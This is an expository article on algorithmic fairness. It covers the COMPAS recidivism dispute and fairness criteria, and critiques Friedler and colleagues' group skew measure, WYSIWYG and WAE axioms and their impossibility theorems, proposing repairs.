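# Fairness impossibility results of Friedler et al. and Corbett-Davies and Goel: what they prove and what they leave open

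## The fairness criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is a research field, mostly in computer science and statistics, that studies decisions about people based on predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its main question is what a decision rule must do to treat groups such as races or sexes fairly. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of fairness, called fairness criteria, and proved that many of them cannot hold at once. There are several such theorems, with different premises, and much confusion comes from treating them as a single result, often called "the impossibility of fairness".

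### The dispute over COMPAS

The COMPAS dispute brought algorithmic fairness to public notice. It began in May 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a news story by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool developed by the company Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when the jail booked them. The software turned the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

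ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. Its journalists counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The analysis covered 7,214 people with two full years of records, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

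The tool's errors differed sharply by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, it mistakenly flagged 44.85% of black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants as risks, with a score of 5 or more. Among those who did have a new arrest, it mistakenly rated 27.99% of black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

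Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, published a formal reply in July 2016. Its main objection, which equivant still makes in *Response to ProPublica*, is that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore how often each group reoffends. Northpointe preferred to ask how many of the people rated as risky reoffend. By ProPublica's own tables, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with high scores did, so a high score means about the same thing to a judge for either group. Among defendants with low scores, 65% of black defendants and 71% of white defendants had no new arrest. These rates are not equal, but the gaps of four and six points are small beside the gaps of about twenty points in the error rates ProPublica emphasized.

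Later researchers mostly confirmed both findings. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, compared defendants with the same score and found similar reoffending rates. Among those with a 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the full range of thresholds for "risky", including the higher one preferred by critics who thought ProPublica's was too low. She also checked whether age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge could explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants before adjusting for these factors, and 1.72 times as high afterwards.

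The two sides differ mainly in their choice of ratio, which matters because the groups have different *base rates*, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. In the Broward data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. These figures call for some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by screening date and reported an important error in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year files.

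Much of the later literature looks only at violent crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports violent-crime rearrest rates of 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants in Broward County. Even these rates depend on which defendants the analyst includes. The rates calculated from ProPublica's tables for the separate violent-crime score are about 14% and 9%. The rate is higher for black defendants in both analyses.

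In research on COMPAS, "reoffends" nearly always means "has a new arrest", but the police never catch some offenders. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the recorded base rates will differ even where the real ones do not. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise the same worry about heavy policing of minority neighbourhoods. They think it is weaker for violent offences, because the racial make-up of people arrested for them is in line with what victims report.

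### Rates, scores and thresholds

A small invented example illustrates the arithmetic behind the dispute. Of 100 defendants, 40 will reoffend, so the base rate is 40%. A tool flags 40 of the 100 as high risk, and 28 of those 40 reoffend.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. Here the tool flags 12 of the 60 people who do not reoffend, so the rate is 20%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool does not flag. It does not flag 12 of the 40 people who reoffend, so the rate is 30%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Of the 40 people the tool flags, 28 reoffend, so the value is 70%.

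All three rates come from the same four cells, but they have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended whom it had not flagged. ProPublica used these two error rates. Northpointe used the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. A defendant who would never have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the tool will flag someone like him. The positive predictive value is more useful to a judge deciding what to make of a flag.

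A flag usually comes from a number. Write Y = 1 if the outcome occurs and Y = 0 if it does not, and let X stand for everything that the decision-maker observes about a person. The *true risk* of a person with characteristics x is then the probability of the outcome given all of that:

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

True risk in this sense depends on the information available. A bank that knows only an applicant's postcode and a bank that also knows her income face different true risks for her, though neither has made a mistake. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most people's risks are close to 0 or 1 when the data are informative and close to the average when they are not. Whatever the data, the mean of the true risks in a group equals the group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates always have different distributions of risk.

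Developers cannot observe true risk directly, so they estimate it with a number called a *risk score*. The score need not be expressed as a probability, and COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Most users turn scores into decisions with a *threshold rule*: they take the action (detain the defendant, refuse the loan) for everyone whose score is at or above a set level. ProPublica's analysis in effect assumed a threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold flags more people, so the false positive rate rises or stays the same, and the false negative rate falls or stays the same.

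### The criteria

Nearly all the fairness criteria in this literature compare groups. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, a and b are two groups, S is the risk score, and D = 1 means that the decision-maker takes the action, such as flagging the person.

*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires that every group receive the decision at the same rate:

Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b)

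With a threshold of 5, COMPAS is far from demographic parity, since it flagged 59% of the black defendants and 35% of the white defendants in ProPublica's data. It is debatable whether this counts against the tool, because demographic parity ignores what people go on to do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this a serious flaw. A lender could satisfy the criterion by accepting creditworthy applicants from one group and the same percentage of applicants from the other, chosen without regard to merit. And where base rates differ, a lender who lent to exactly the people who will repay would violate it. The criterion is easier to justify in settings such as hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers.

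Hardt and colleagues proposed *equalized odds* instead. It requires that false positive rates be equal across groups and that false negative rates be equal too. In one line:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the equation requires equal false positive rates across groups. With y = 1, it requires the tool to catch the same share of true reoffenders in each group, and therefore to miss the same share. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions because it makes no errors. ProPublica in effect complained that COMPAS fails equalized odds, though its journalists did not use the term. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which requires equality only among people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

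Northpointe's defence was that the positive predictive value is the same in every group, a condition known as *predictive parity*:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Corbett-Davies and Goel use *classification parity* for all criteria that equalise a rate computed from a table of decisions and outcomes like the one above. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are examples. On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about which form of classification parity to prefer.

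*Calibration* concerns scores and not decisions. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

Calibration resembles predictive parity, and for a score with only two values it implies predictive parity. With a finer scale, a score can be calibrated and still violate predictive parity. Suppose that a score of 6 means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, that a 9 means a 90% chance in both, and that a court flags everyone who scores 6 or higher. If most of the flagged people in one group have a 9 and most of those in the other have a 6, flags will be correct more often in the first group, even though each score means the same thing in both. Chouldechova makes the general point that the positive predictive value depends on how a group's scores are distributed above the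 threshold, which calibration does not determine.

Calibration in this sense also leaves open what a score means, as long as it means the same for everyone. A COMPAS score of 7 went with a reoffending rate of about 60% in both groups, which is enough for calibration at that score, though nobody would guess 60% from the number 7. *Probability calibration* is the stronger condition that scores are correct as probabilities within each group. A score of 0.3 must mean that the outcome occurs 30% of the time:

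Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

Authors often call both conditions "calibration", but a proof that needs the stronger one may fail under the weaker one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) assume the stronger one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They add two *balance* conditions, which extend the idea of equal error rates from flags to scores. The average score of people who will reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who will not.

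*Individual fairness* has a different starting point. It comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and it requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Groups do not appear in it at all. Dwork and colleagues allow the rule to use chance, so that a person x receives a probability distribution over decisions, M(x). They then suppose a measure d(x, x′) of how much two people x and x′ differ in the respects that matter for the task, and they require

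distance(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

If two defendants differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then under the simplest way of comparing distributions their chances of detention may differ by at most ten percentage points. A rule that treats everybody identically passes trivially, so the criterion is only interesting when the decision-maker also has a goal that gives them a reason to tell people apart. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the measure d is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Without such a measure, nobody can use the criterion to judge whether a particular decision was fair.

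### Three results that share a name

The phrase "the impossibility of fairness" may refer to any of three claims.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that guaranteeing individual fairness requires assuming that the recorded data preserve the true differences between people. Guarantees of equal treatment for groups, they argue, rest on the conflicting assumption that the groups are nearly alike underneath.

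Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no score can have probability calibration and meet both balance conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Chouldechova proved the counterpart for flags in a paper last revised in 2017. When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds cannot both hold, except in degenerate cases.

Fairness criteria can also conflict with utility, the balance of benefits over costs that a decision-maker hopes to achieve. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that the rule with the highest utility will almost always violate criteria that demand equal rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a much-changed version of the 2018 paper, makes the same argument.

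If every group had the same base rate, the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova identified would disappear, but the conflict with utility would generally remain. Two groups with the same average risk can still differ in how many of their members are far above that average, and a single threshold will then flag more people in one group than in the other. Equal base rates in the records would also leave open the question Friedler and colleagues raise, which is whether the records describe people correctly in the first place.

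## How Friedler and colleagues model a decision

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision as a chain of maps between *spaces*. A space is a set of people or outcomes with a distance between any two of them, where a small distance means that the two are alike. The chain starts with the process that turns a person into a record, whereas most fairness criteria take the records as given and compare decisions with them. Friedler and colleagues define bias and discrimination in terms of how distances change along the chain.

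### Grit, a survey score and an admission

Friedler and colleagues use college admissions as their main example. Suppose an admissions office wants applicants with high potential and believes that potential depends on grit, roughly passion and perseverance in pursuing a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly. Psychologists estimate it from self-report questionnaires, so the office has to rely on a survey score when it decides whom to admit.

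The *construct space* contains the qualities on which the office would ideally base its decision, in this case grit. Friedler and colleagues assume that distances in this space are correct, so two applicants are close if they really are alike for the purpose of the task. The *observed space* contains the data the office has, such as survey scores. The *decision space* contains the possible outcomes. It also has a distance, which might be 0 between two admissions and 1 between an admission and a rejection.

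Ideally the office would apply a rule to applicants' true qualities, but in practice it applies a rule to their records and hopes that the results are about the same. A recorded feature may be a noisy version of one quality, a mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some qualities may not be reflected in the data at all. Other decisions have the same structure. A tool that predicts reoffending might use age as a stand-in for a defendant's aversion to risk, and an employer might use years of experience as a stand-in for knowledge of the job.

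### Three measures of changed distance

*Additive distortion* is the largest change that a map makes to the distance between any two people. For a map f from a space X to a space Y, it is the smallest number ρ such that, for every pair p and q,

|d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ

Three applicants might have true grit of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and survey scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The true distances between them are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the distances between their scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distances change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the distortion is the largest of these changes, 0.3. One badly measured pair makes the distortion large, even if the survey is accurate for everyone else.

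*Wasserstein distance* compares two groups in the same space. Picture each group as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, divided equally among the positions of its members. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting work as weight times distance moved. A plan for moving the earth is a *coupling*, ν, which records how much weight goes from each position y in one group to each position y′ in the other:

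W = minimum over ν of Σ d(y, y′) ν(y, y′)

Suppose one group has members at 0.2 and 0.6, and the other has members at 0.4 and 0.9. The best plan moves 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9. Each move carries half the weight, so the Wasserstein distance is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. Moving 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.4 instead would give (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45.

This does not work across two spaces, because there is no distance between a level of grit and an admission. *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* gets round the problem by comparing distances with distances:

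GW = ½ × minimum over ν of Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)| ν(x, y) ν(x′, y′)

The sum runs over all pairs x, x′ in one space and all pairs y, y′ in the other. For a given matching of the points in the two spaces, the formula takes the average difference between the spaces in the distance between two randomly drawn matched points, then halves it. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the result for the best possible matching. Suppose that two applicants are 1 apart in grit and 0.4 apart in survey score. Half of all random draws pick the same applicant twice and give a difference of 0, while the other half give a difference of 0.6. The average is 0.3, which is halved to 0.15. For any two spaces with two equally weighted points each, the result is a quarter of the difference between the two distances.

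This is the standard definition, which Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026) also give in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*. The formula in the 2016 paper omits the coupling from the sum, evidently by mistake, since without it most spaces would be at a positive distance from themselves. The paper also gives the time to compute the distance for n points as n⁶, which is wrong unless P = NP. Breitung and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gives a simpler proof for the version with squared differences. The n⁶ figure probably comes from matching the n² pairs in one space freely to the n² pairs in the other, but under the definition, a single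 matching of people must determine how all the pairs are matched. Soh notes that the usual software finds only local or approximate solutions.

### Group skew

*Group skew* is meant to detect whether a map treats groups differently. In an invented example, groups A and B have the same grit, but the survey halves the score of everyone in group B. The office admits anyone who scores at least 0.5, and 1 stands for admission.

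| Applicant | Grit | Survey score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each group becomes a single point, and the distance between two points is the Wasserstein distance between their groups. Groups A and B are 0 apart in grit and 0.3 apart in survey score. The *between-groups distance*, ρ_b, is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between these two arrangements of points, divided by the number of pairs of groups. There is only one pair here, so ρ_b equals the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is a quarter of 0.3, or 0.075.

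Next, look inside each group. The distance between the members of group A does not change. The members of group B go from 0.4 apart to 0.2 apart, which gives a Gromov–Wasserstein distance of 0.05. The *within-group distance*, ρ_w, is the average over the groups, or 0.025. Group skew is the ratio:

σ = ρ_b / ρ_w = 0.075 / 0.025 = 3

Friedler and colleagues compare this ratio to the analysis of variance, a statistical method that measures differences between groups relative to differences within them. If a map leaves every distance within every group unchanged, ρ_w is zero and the ratio is undefined. To prevent this, they shift every point at random by up to a small amount δ before calculating the ratio, which adds an amount on the order of δ to both the numerator and the denominator.

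Friedler and colleagues define three terms, each with a tolerance t. *Structural bias* occurs when the group skew from construct space to observed space is greater than t. *Direct discrimination* occurs when the skew from observed space to decision space is greater than t. A decision process is *non-discriminatory* if the skew from construct space to decision space is at most t. As a real example of structural bias, they cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American test-takers.

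"Direct discrimination" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers only how the decision rule treats the records, so an office that faithfully follows a biased survey does not commit it. In the invented case, ignoring random noise, the skew is 3 for the survey and 0.5 for the admissions rule.

### Testing the measure

The skew over the whole route in the same case is 1. The paper does not set a value for t, but it informally describes structural bias as more distortion between groups than within them, which suggests a value of 1. With that value, the process counts as non-discriminatory, even though B2 has as much grit as A2 and the office rejected B2 only because of the survey. The skew is no higher because yes-or-no decisions increase the distance between A1 and A2 from 0.4 to 1 and reduce the distance between B1 and B2 to 0. These large changes within the groups increase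 the denominator of the fraction.

A worse problem is that distances have no sign. Suppose that everyone in group A has grit 0 and everyone in group B has grit 1, and that the office admits all of group A and rejects all of group B. The groups are 1 apart in grit and 1 apart in decisions, so the between-groups distance is 0. Admitting all of group B and rejecting all of group A would produce the same skew. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the general result that the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between two spaces is zero whenever some map between them preserves all distances and weights, as a mirror image does.

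Searching for the best matching also ignores who received which decision. Suppose three members of a group have grit 0, 0.1 and 1, and the office rates them 1, 0 and 0.1 respectively. The person with the least grit gets the best rating. But the ratings are the same three numbers as the levels of grit, so a perfect matching exists and the within-group distance is 0. The additive distortion of the actual assignment is 0.9.

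Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, describe a case that combines the two difficulties. Half of each group is qualified, and a model classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other group incorrectly. Half of each group still gets a favourable decision. They use the case to show a limit of their own measure of discrimination, but it also applies to group skew, which is the same for this model as for a perfect one. They also find the Gromov–Wasserstein definition harder to compute and to reason about than their own.

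*FairSight* (2019), a visual tool for examining rankings, avoids part of this. It calculates group skew from the actual pairs of people instead of searching for a best matching. It also adds a signed score for individuals, which shows whether someone ranks above or below the people most similar to them, but its group skew still has no sign.

The ratio itself also has faults. If a survey subtracts 0.3 from the score of everyone in group B, which is about the simplest form bias could take, all distances within the groups stay the same. Only the random noise then keeps the denominator above zero, and halving δ roughly doubles the skew. Friedler and colleagues call a zero denominator unlikely, but a constant penalty without noise always produces one.

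They also want group skew to be unaffected by a change of scale that applies equally to all groups, but it is affected. If group A has grit levels of 0.4 and 0.5, group B has 0.7 and 0.8, and the survey halves everyone's score, the distance between the groups falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the distance within each falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The skew is 3, the same as for the survey that halved only group B's scores.

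Finally, ρ_b shrinks as the number of groups grows, because Gromov–Wasserstein distance is already an average over pairs and the definition of ρ_b divides it again by the number of pairs. If all groups are the same size and every pair moves apart by the same amount, ρ_b is 25 times smaller with ten groups than with two.

So group skew is much less sound than the informal idea behind it, which is that measurement can distort differences between groups more than differences within them. A low group skew is poor evidence that a process treats groups fairly.

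### The two axioms

Even a better measure would need values for the construct space, which nobody can observe. Friedler and colleagues therefore consider two assumptions that could substitute for observing it.

*What you see is what you get* (WYSIWYG) is the assumption that observed data preserve the true differences between people. Formally, there is a map from the construct space to the observed space with an additive distortion of at most ε, a small number such as 0.01. An admissions office that accepts WYSIWYG believes that some combination of test scores and school grades correctly compares applicants' true abilities. The formal definition is too weak to support that belief, because it requires only that some map with low distortion exist. Even if the office shuffled everyone's scores, a map that undid the shuffle would satisfy the definition. The assumption is useful only if the actual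 process of observation has low distortion.

*We're all equal* (WAE) is the assumption that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups there is less than some small ε. Individuals may still differ by any amount. An office that accepts WAE will attribute any sizeable gap between groups' survey scores to the survey. Structural bias can exist without WAE, since a biased survey may widen a real gap. But people who suspect structural bias know little else about the construct space, and Friedler and colleagues expect them to assume WAE often in practice.

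The two axioms are logically compatible. If groups are within 0.01 of each other in the construct space, and observation changes no distance by more than 0.01, then the groups are within 0.02 of each other in the records. Both axioms can hold when the recorded gap is that small, but a larger gap means that at least one is false. The theorems in the 2016 paper concern what each axiom allows a decision-maker to guarantee.

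WAE can also be read as saying that the groups do differ but the decision-maker ought to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues put both readings under one axiom because, they say, the mathematical outcome is the same.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think that this merges the potential people are born with and the abilities they have developed. They add a *potential space* that comes before the construct space. In their hiring example, every group has the same average potential for sales work at birth, but members of a poorer group more often have to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, so they end up less qualified. If the construct space contains present ability, WAE is false for these candidates, and measurement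 error does not explain the gap.

This objection is correct but incomplete. The two readings agree mathematically only if the construct space is redefined to contain potential and the observation process to include everything that has happened since birth. The admissions example in the 2016 paper allows this redefinition. One office might care about ability at the time of admission, another about ability at birth, and a third about what applicants would be like if they all had the same class background.

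Friedler and colleagues use the economist John Roemer's 1998 book *Equality of Opportunity* to explain how people choose between the axioms. Roemer holds that society should not count bad luck or the circumstances of birth against people, but may hold them responsible for their effort and choices. People disagree about when in life society should stop levelling the playing field. On this account, WAE suits decisions made before that point, and WYSIWYG may suit decisions made after it, when only effort should count.

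Roemer's distinction helps settle what belongs in the construct space, but it cannot settle whether the data measure those constructs well. An admissions officer who believes that only effort should count, but that the grit survey measures effort badly for some groups, has no reason to accept WYSIWYG.

### Four spaces in the 2021 version

The 2016 paper has a single decision space, and its examples put two different things there: the decision to admit someone, and the person's later performance in college. The 2021 version separates ideal decisions from observed ones, just as the original separated ideal features from observed ones. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, summarise the resulting four spaces, which in the admissions example look like this:

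| | Construct | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Grit | Survey score |
| Decisions | Success in college | College grades |

The change matters because prediction tools are trained on recorded outcomes, and those records can be wrong too. In the COMPAS dispute, new arrests served as a proxy for new crimes. With four spaces, someone can accept one axiom for features and another for decisions. They might trust the survey but doubt that grades reflect success equally well for every group.

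The revised version also states its definitions in words. Group skew is the extent to which a map treats groups as a whole differently, and WYSIWYG is the assumption that observation preserves people's relative positions. These definitions avoid the faults of the 2016 formula, but an auditor cannot calculate anything from them.

Poe and El Mestari reject the construct spaces. Since nobody can know what is in them, they argue, any skew between construct and observed space depends on an assumed mapping between them. They also argue that a decision-maker may want a specific standard, such as loan default, rather than an abstract one, such as creditworthiness. The model can accommodate a lender who cares only about default, because the construct and the record of it are then the same thing. But a court that wants to prevent crime and treats arrest records as a measure of it is already assuming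 something about how the two are linked. Poe and El Mestari also misread group skew as meaning that groups differ. If two groups are far apart in the construct space and equally far apart in the records, the between-groups distance is zero.

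## What Friedler and colleagues prove

The 2016 paper by Friedler and colleagues contains three theorems about what a decision-maker can guarantee without seeing the construct space. Two assume WYSIWYG and the third assumes WAE. All three have gaps, but most of the gaps are easy to repair. The paper's broadest claim is that the two worldviews require different decision rules. Friedler and colleagues support this claim with examples rather than a proof, though it has a short proof in a simple case.

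### Goals and mechanisms

In the 2016 paper, individual fairness is a property of the whole route from people's true qualities to the decisions they receive. Fix two distances, u and v. A process is (u, v)-fair if any two people who are within u of each other in the construct space receive decisions within v of each other:

d_construct(x, y) ≤ u implies d_decision(x, y) ≤ v

The definition places no condition on people further apart than u, whereas the condition of Dwork and colleagues applies to every pair and allows decisions to differ more as people differ more. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) note in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that neither condition covers everything the other does.

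An admissions office can apply a rule only to records, so Friedler and colleagues define a *mechanism* as a map from the observed space to the decision space. They require every mechanism to be *rich*, meaning that it assigns every possible decision to at least one person. This excludes trivially fair rules, such as rejecting everybody.

An *individual fairness mechanism* is a rich mechanism whose additive distortion is at most some tolerance ε′. A *group fairness mechanism* is a rich mechanism that puts all groups within Wasserstein distance ε′ of each other in the decision space. For yes-or-no decisions, this distance is the difference between the groups' admission rates, so a group fairness mechanism with ε′ = 0 satisfies demographic parity.

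The formal definition of an individual fairness mechanism is stricter than the informal one. Friedler and colleagues informally describe a mechanism that treats people similarly if their records are close and *can* treat them differently if their records are far apart. But distortion counts changes in distance in both directions, so the mechanism *must* treat people differently when their records are far apart. If three applicants have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the office can only admit or reject, at least two of them will receive the same decision. Their records are at least 0.5 apart, so the distortion is at least 0.5. With yes-or-no decisions, the tolerance can be small only if the records fall into two tight clusters about 1 apart.

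### What accurate records guarantee

Under WYSIWYG, an individual fairness mechanism makes the whole process fair (Theorem 4.1). To prove this, suppose observation changes the distance between any two people by at most ε, and the mechanism changes it by at most ε′. Two people who start within u of each other then have records within u + ε and decisions within u + ε + ε′, so the process is (u, u + ε + ε′)-fair. For example, suppose two applicants differ by 0.05 in grit. If the survey changes distances by at most 0.01 and the mechanism by at most 0.02, their decisions differ by at most 0.08.

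The paper gives the final tolerance as a function of the two distortions alone, but the tolerance also depends on u. In addition, the theorem needs the actual observation process to have low distortion, which the formal definition of WYSIWYG does not require.

In their introduction, Friedler and colleagues promise a matching impossibility result, namely that nobody can guarantee fairness without WYSIWYG. None of their three theorems states this, and the only negative one, Theorem 4.2, assumes WYSIWYG.

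The missing result is true for an office that knows nothing about how people's traits are turned into records. Under any rich mechanism, some record leads to admission and another to rejection. The office can't rule out that those two records belong to people with identical grit, in which case it has treated them unfairly.

Fair decisions can still be possible when WYSIWYG is false. Suppose the survey halves the score of everyone in group B, and the office knows this. The survey distorts distances badly and shows structural bias, but the office can double group B's scores and then decide fairly. The office needs to know how observation works, and WYSIWYG is one special case of such knowledge. The paper therefore goes too far when it later says that no mechanism can guarantee fairness if there is structural bias. Elsewhere, Friedler and colleagues allow for the exception, remarking that true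 similarity is unknowable unless one assumes WYSIWYG or somebody supplies the map from people to records. They also mention an algorithm by Joseph, Kearns and others that tries to learn such a map for each group.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Theorem 4.2 concerns discrete decisions, such as admission and rejection, where any two different decisions are a distance of 1 apart. Friedler and colleagues prove that under WYSIWYG with tolerance ε, no rich mechanism making such decisions is (δ − ε, v)-fair, for any δ and v below 1. They conclude that discrete decisions rule out fairness.

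As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose there are only two applicants, with scores of 0 and 10, and the office admits the one with 10. The mechanism is rich, and the scores may be perfectly accurate. But the two applicants are not similar, so neither is treated worse than a similar applicant.

The mistake is in the step meant to find two neighbours with different decisions. Friedler and colleagues draw a ball around one applicant and enlarge it until it contains someone with a different decision. They then claim that some small ball near the edge must contain both decisions, "since f is injective". An injective rule never gives two people the same decision, which is impossible when there are more people than decisions. They may have meant the observation process, which they do assume is injective, but that would not fix the proof, because the theorem still fails for the two applicants at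 0 and 10, who have different records.

The argument needs data without gaps. Suppose that any two applicants are the ends of a chain of applicants, each at most δ from the next in the records. Then the proof goes as follows:

1. Because the mechanism is rich, the office rejects someone and admits someone else. Walk along the chain from the first person to the second.
2. Somewhere on the way the decision changes. The two people on either side of the change have records at most δ apart.
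3. Observation has changed the distance between them by at most ε, so they are at most δ + ε apart in the construct space.
4. Their decisions are 1 apart. The process is therefore not (δ + ε, v)-fair for any v below 1.

The original has δ − ε where the proof gives δ + ε, and the difference matters. If accurate scores come in whole hundredths, then δ is 0.01, and people with different scores are at least that far apart. Every rule that follows the scores is then fair at any distance below 0.01, because people that close have the same score and are treated the same.

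The repaired theorem shows that unfair pairs exist, but not how many. Suppose 101 applicants have accurate scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the office admits everyone who scores 0.5 or more. There are 199 pairs of applicants whose scores are within 0.02 of each other. The cut-off separates three of these pairs, and one is enough to violate the definition.

The theorem also depends on treating any two different decisions as 1 apart. If a college awards scholarships of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the fees, neighbouring awards would naturally count as 0.25 apart. The awards are still discrete, but a sensible rule would give similar applicants awards at most 0.25 apart. The theorem is about large jumps between decisions, and discreteness produces such jumps only when there are few options.

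Wu and colleagues prove a theorem similar to the repaired one. They assume that the set of possible records is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A yes-or-no rule on such a set either gives everyone the same decision or gives opposite decisions to pairs of people who are arbitrarily close together. In the second case, no fixed multiple of the distance between people can limit the difference in how the rule treats them. This proof also has a small gap, because it works only if the distance used to measure similarity approaches zero as records approach each other. A measure that counts any two different people as completely dissimilar would make every rule fair.

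### Decisions by lottery

Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem because their condition limits only how much people's *chances* of admission differ. For example, an office could admit an applicant with a score of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability s. Applicants 0.01 apart in score would then have chances 0.01 apart, with no jump. In the 2016 paper's terms, the decision space is now the whole interval from 0 to 1, and using the score as the chance preserves distances, so Theorem 4.1 applies and Theorem 4.2 does not.

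The lottery can be limited to some applicants. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the decision-maker assigns a loss to each possible decision about each person, then picks the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the fairness condition. Finding this rule is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The measure of similarity affects how much randomness the best rule contains. If a difference of 0.1 in score counts as complete dissimilarity, the office may reject everyone below 0.45 and admit everyone above 0.55. It needs a lottery only for those in between, whose chances of admission rise steadily from 0 to 1 as their scores increase.

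Dwork and colleagues also consider comparing chances by their ratio instead of their difference, which is much stricter at the extremes. An applicant with no chance is then infinitely far from one with a tiny chance, so the office cannot reject anyone for certain unless it rejects everyone for certain.

The main objection to lotteries is that people with similar chances can receive different decisions. If the office flips a separate coin for each applicant, two identical applicants with a chance of 0.5 will receive different decisions half the time. Wu and colleagues add that the same person might receive a different answer each time they apply, which many would find unfair in itself. People could also exploit this by applying repeatedly, because a rule that is right 99% of the time about each person will probably make a mistake if someone applies a few hundred times.

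Their simplest remedy is to draw a single threshold r at random between 0 and 1 and admit everyone whose chance is at least r. Each applicant's chance stays the same. Two applicants receive different decisions only if r falls between their chances, which happens with probability equal to the difference between those chances, so identical applicants always receive the same decision.

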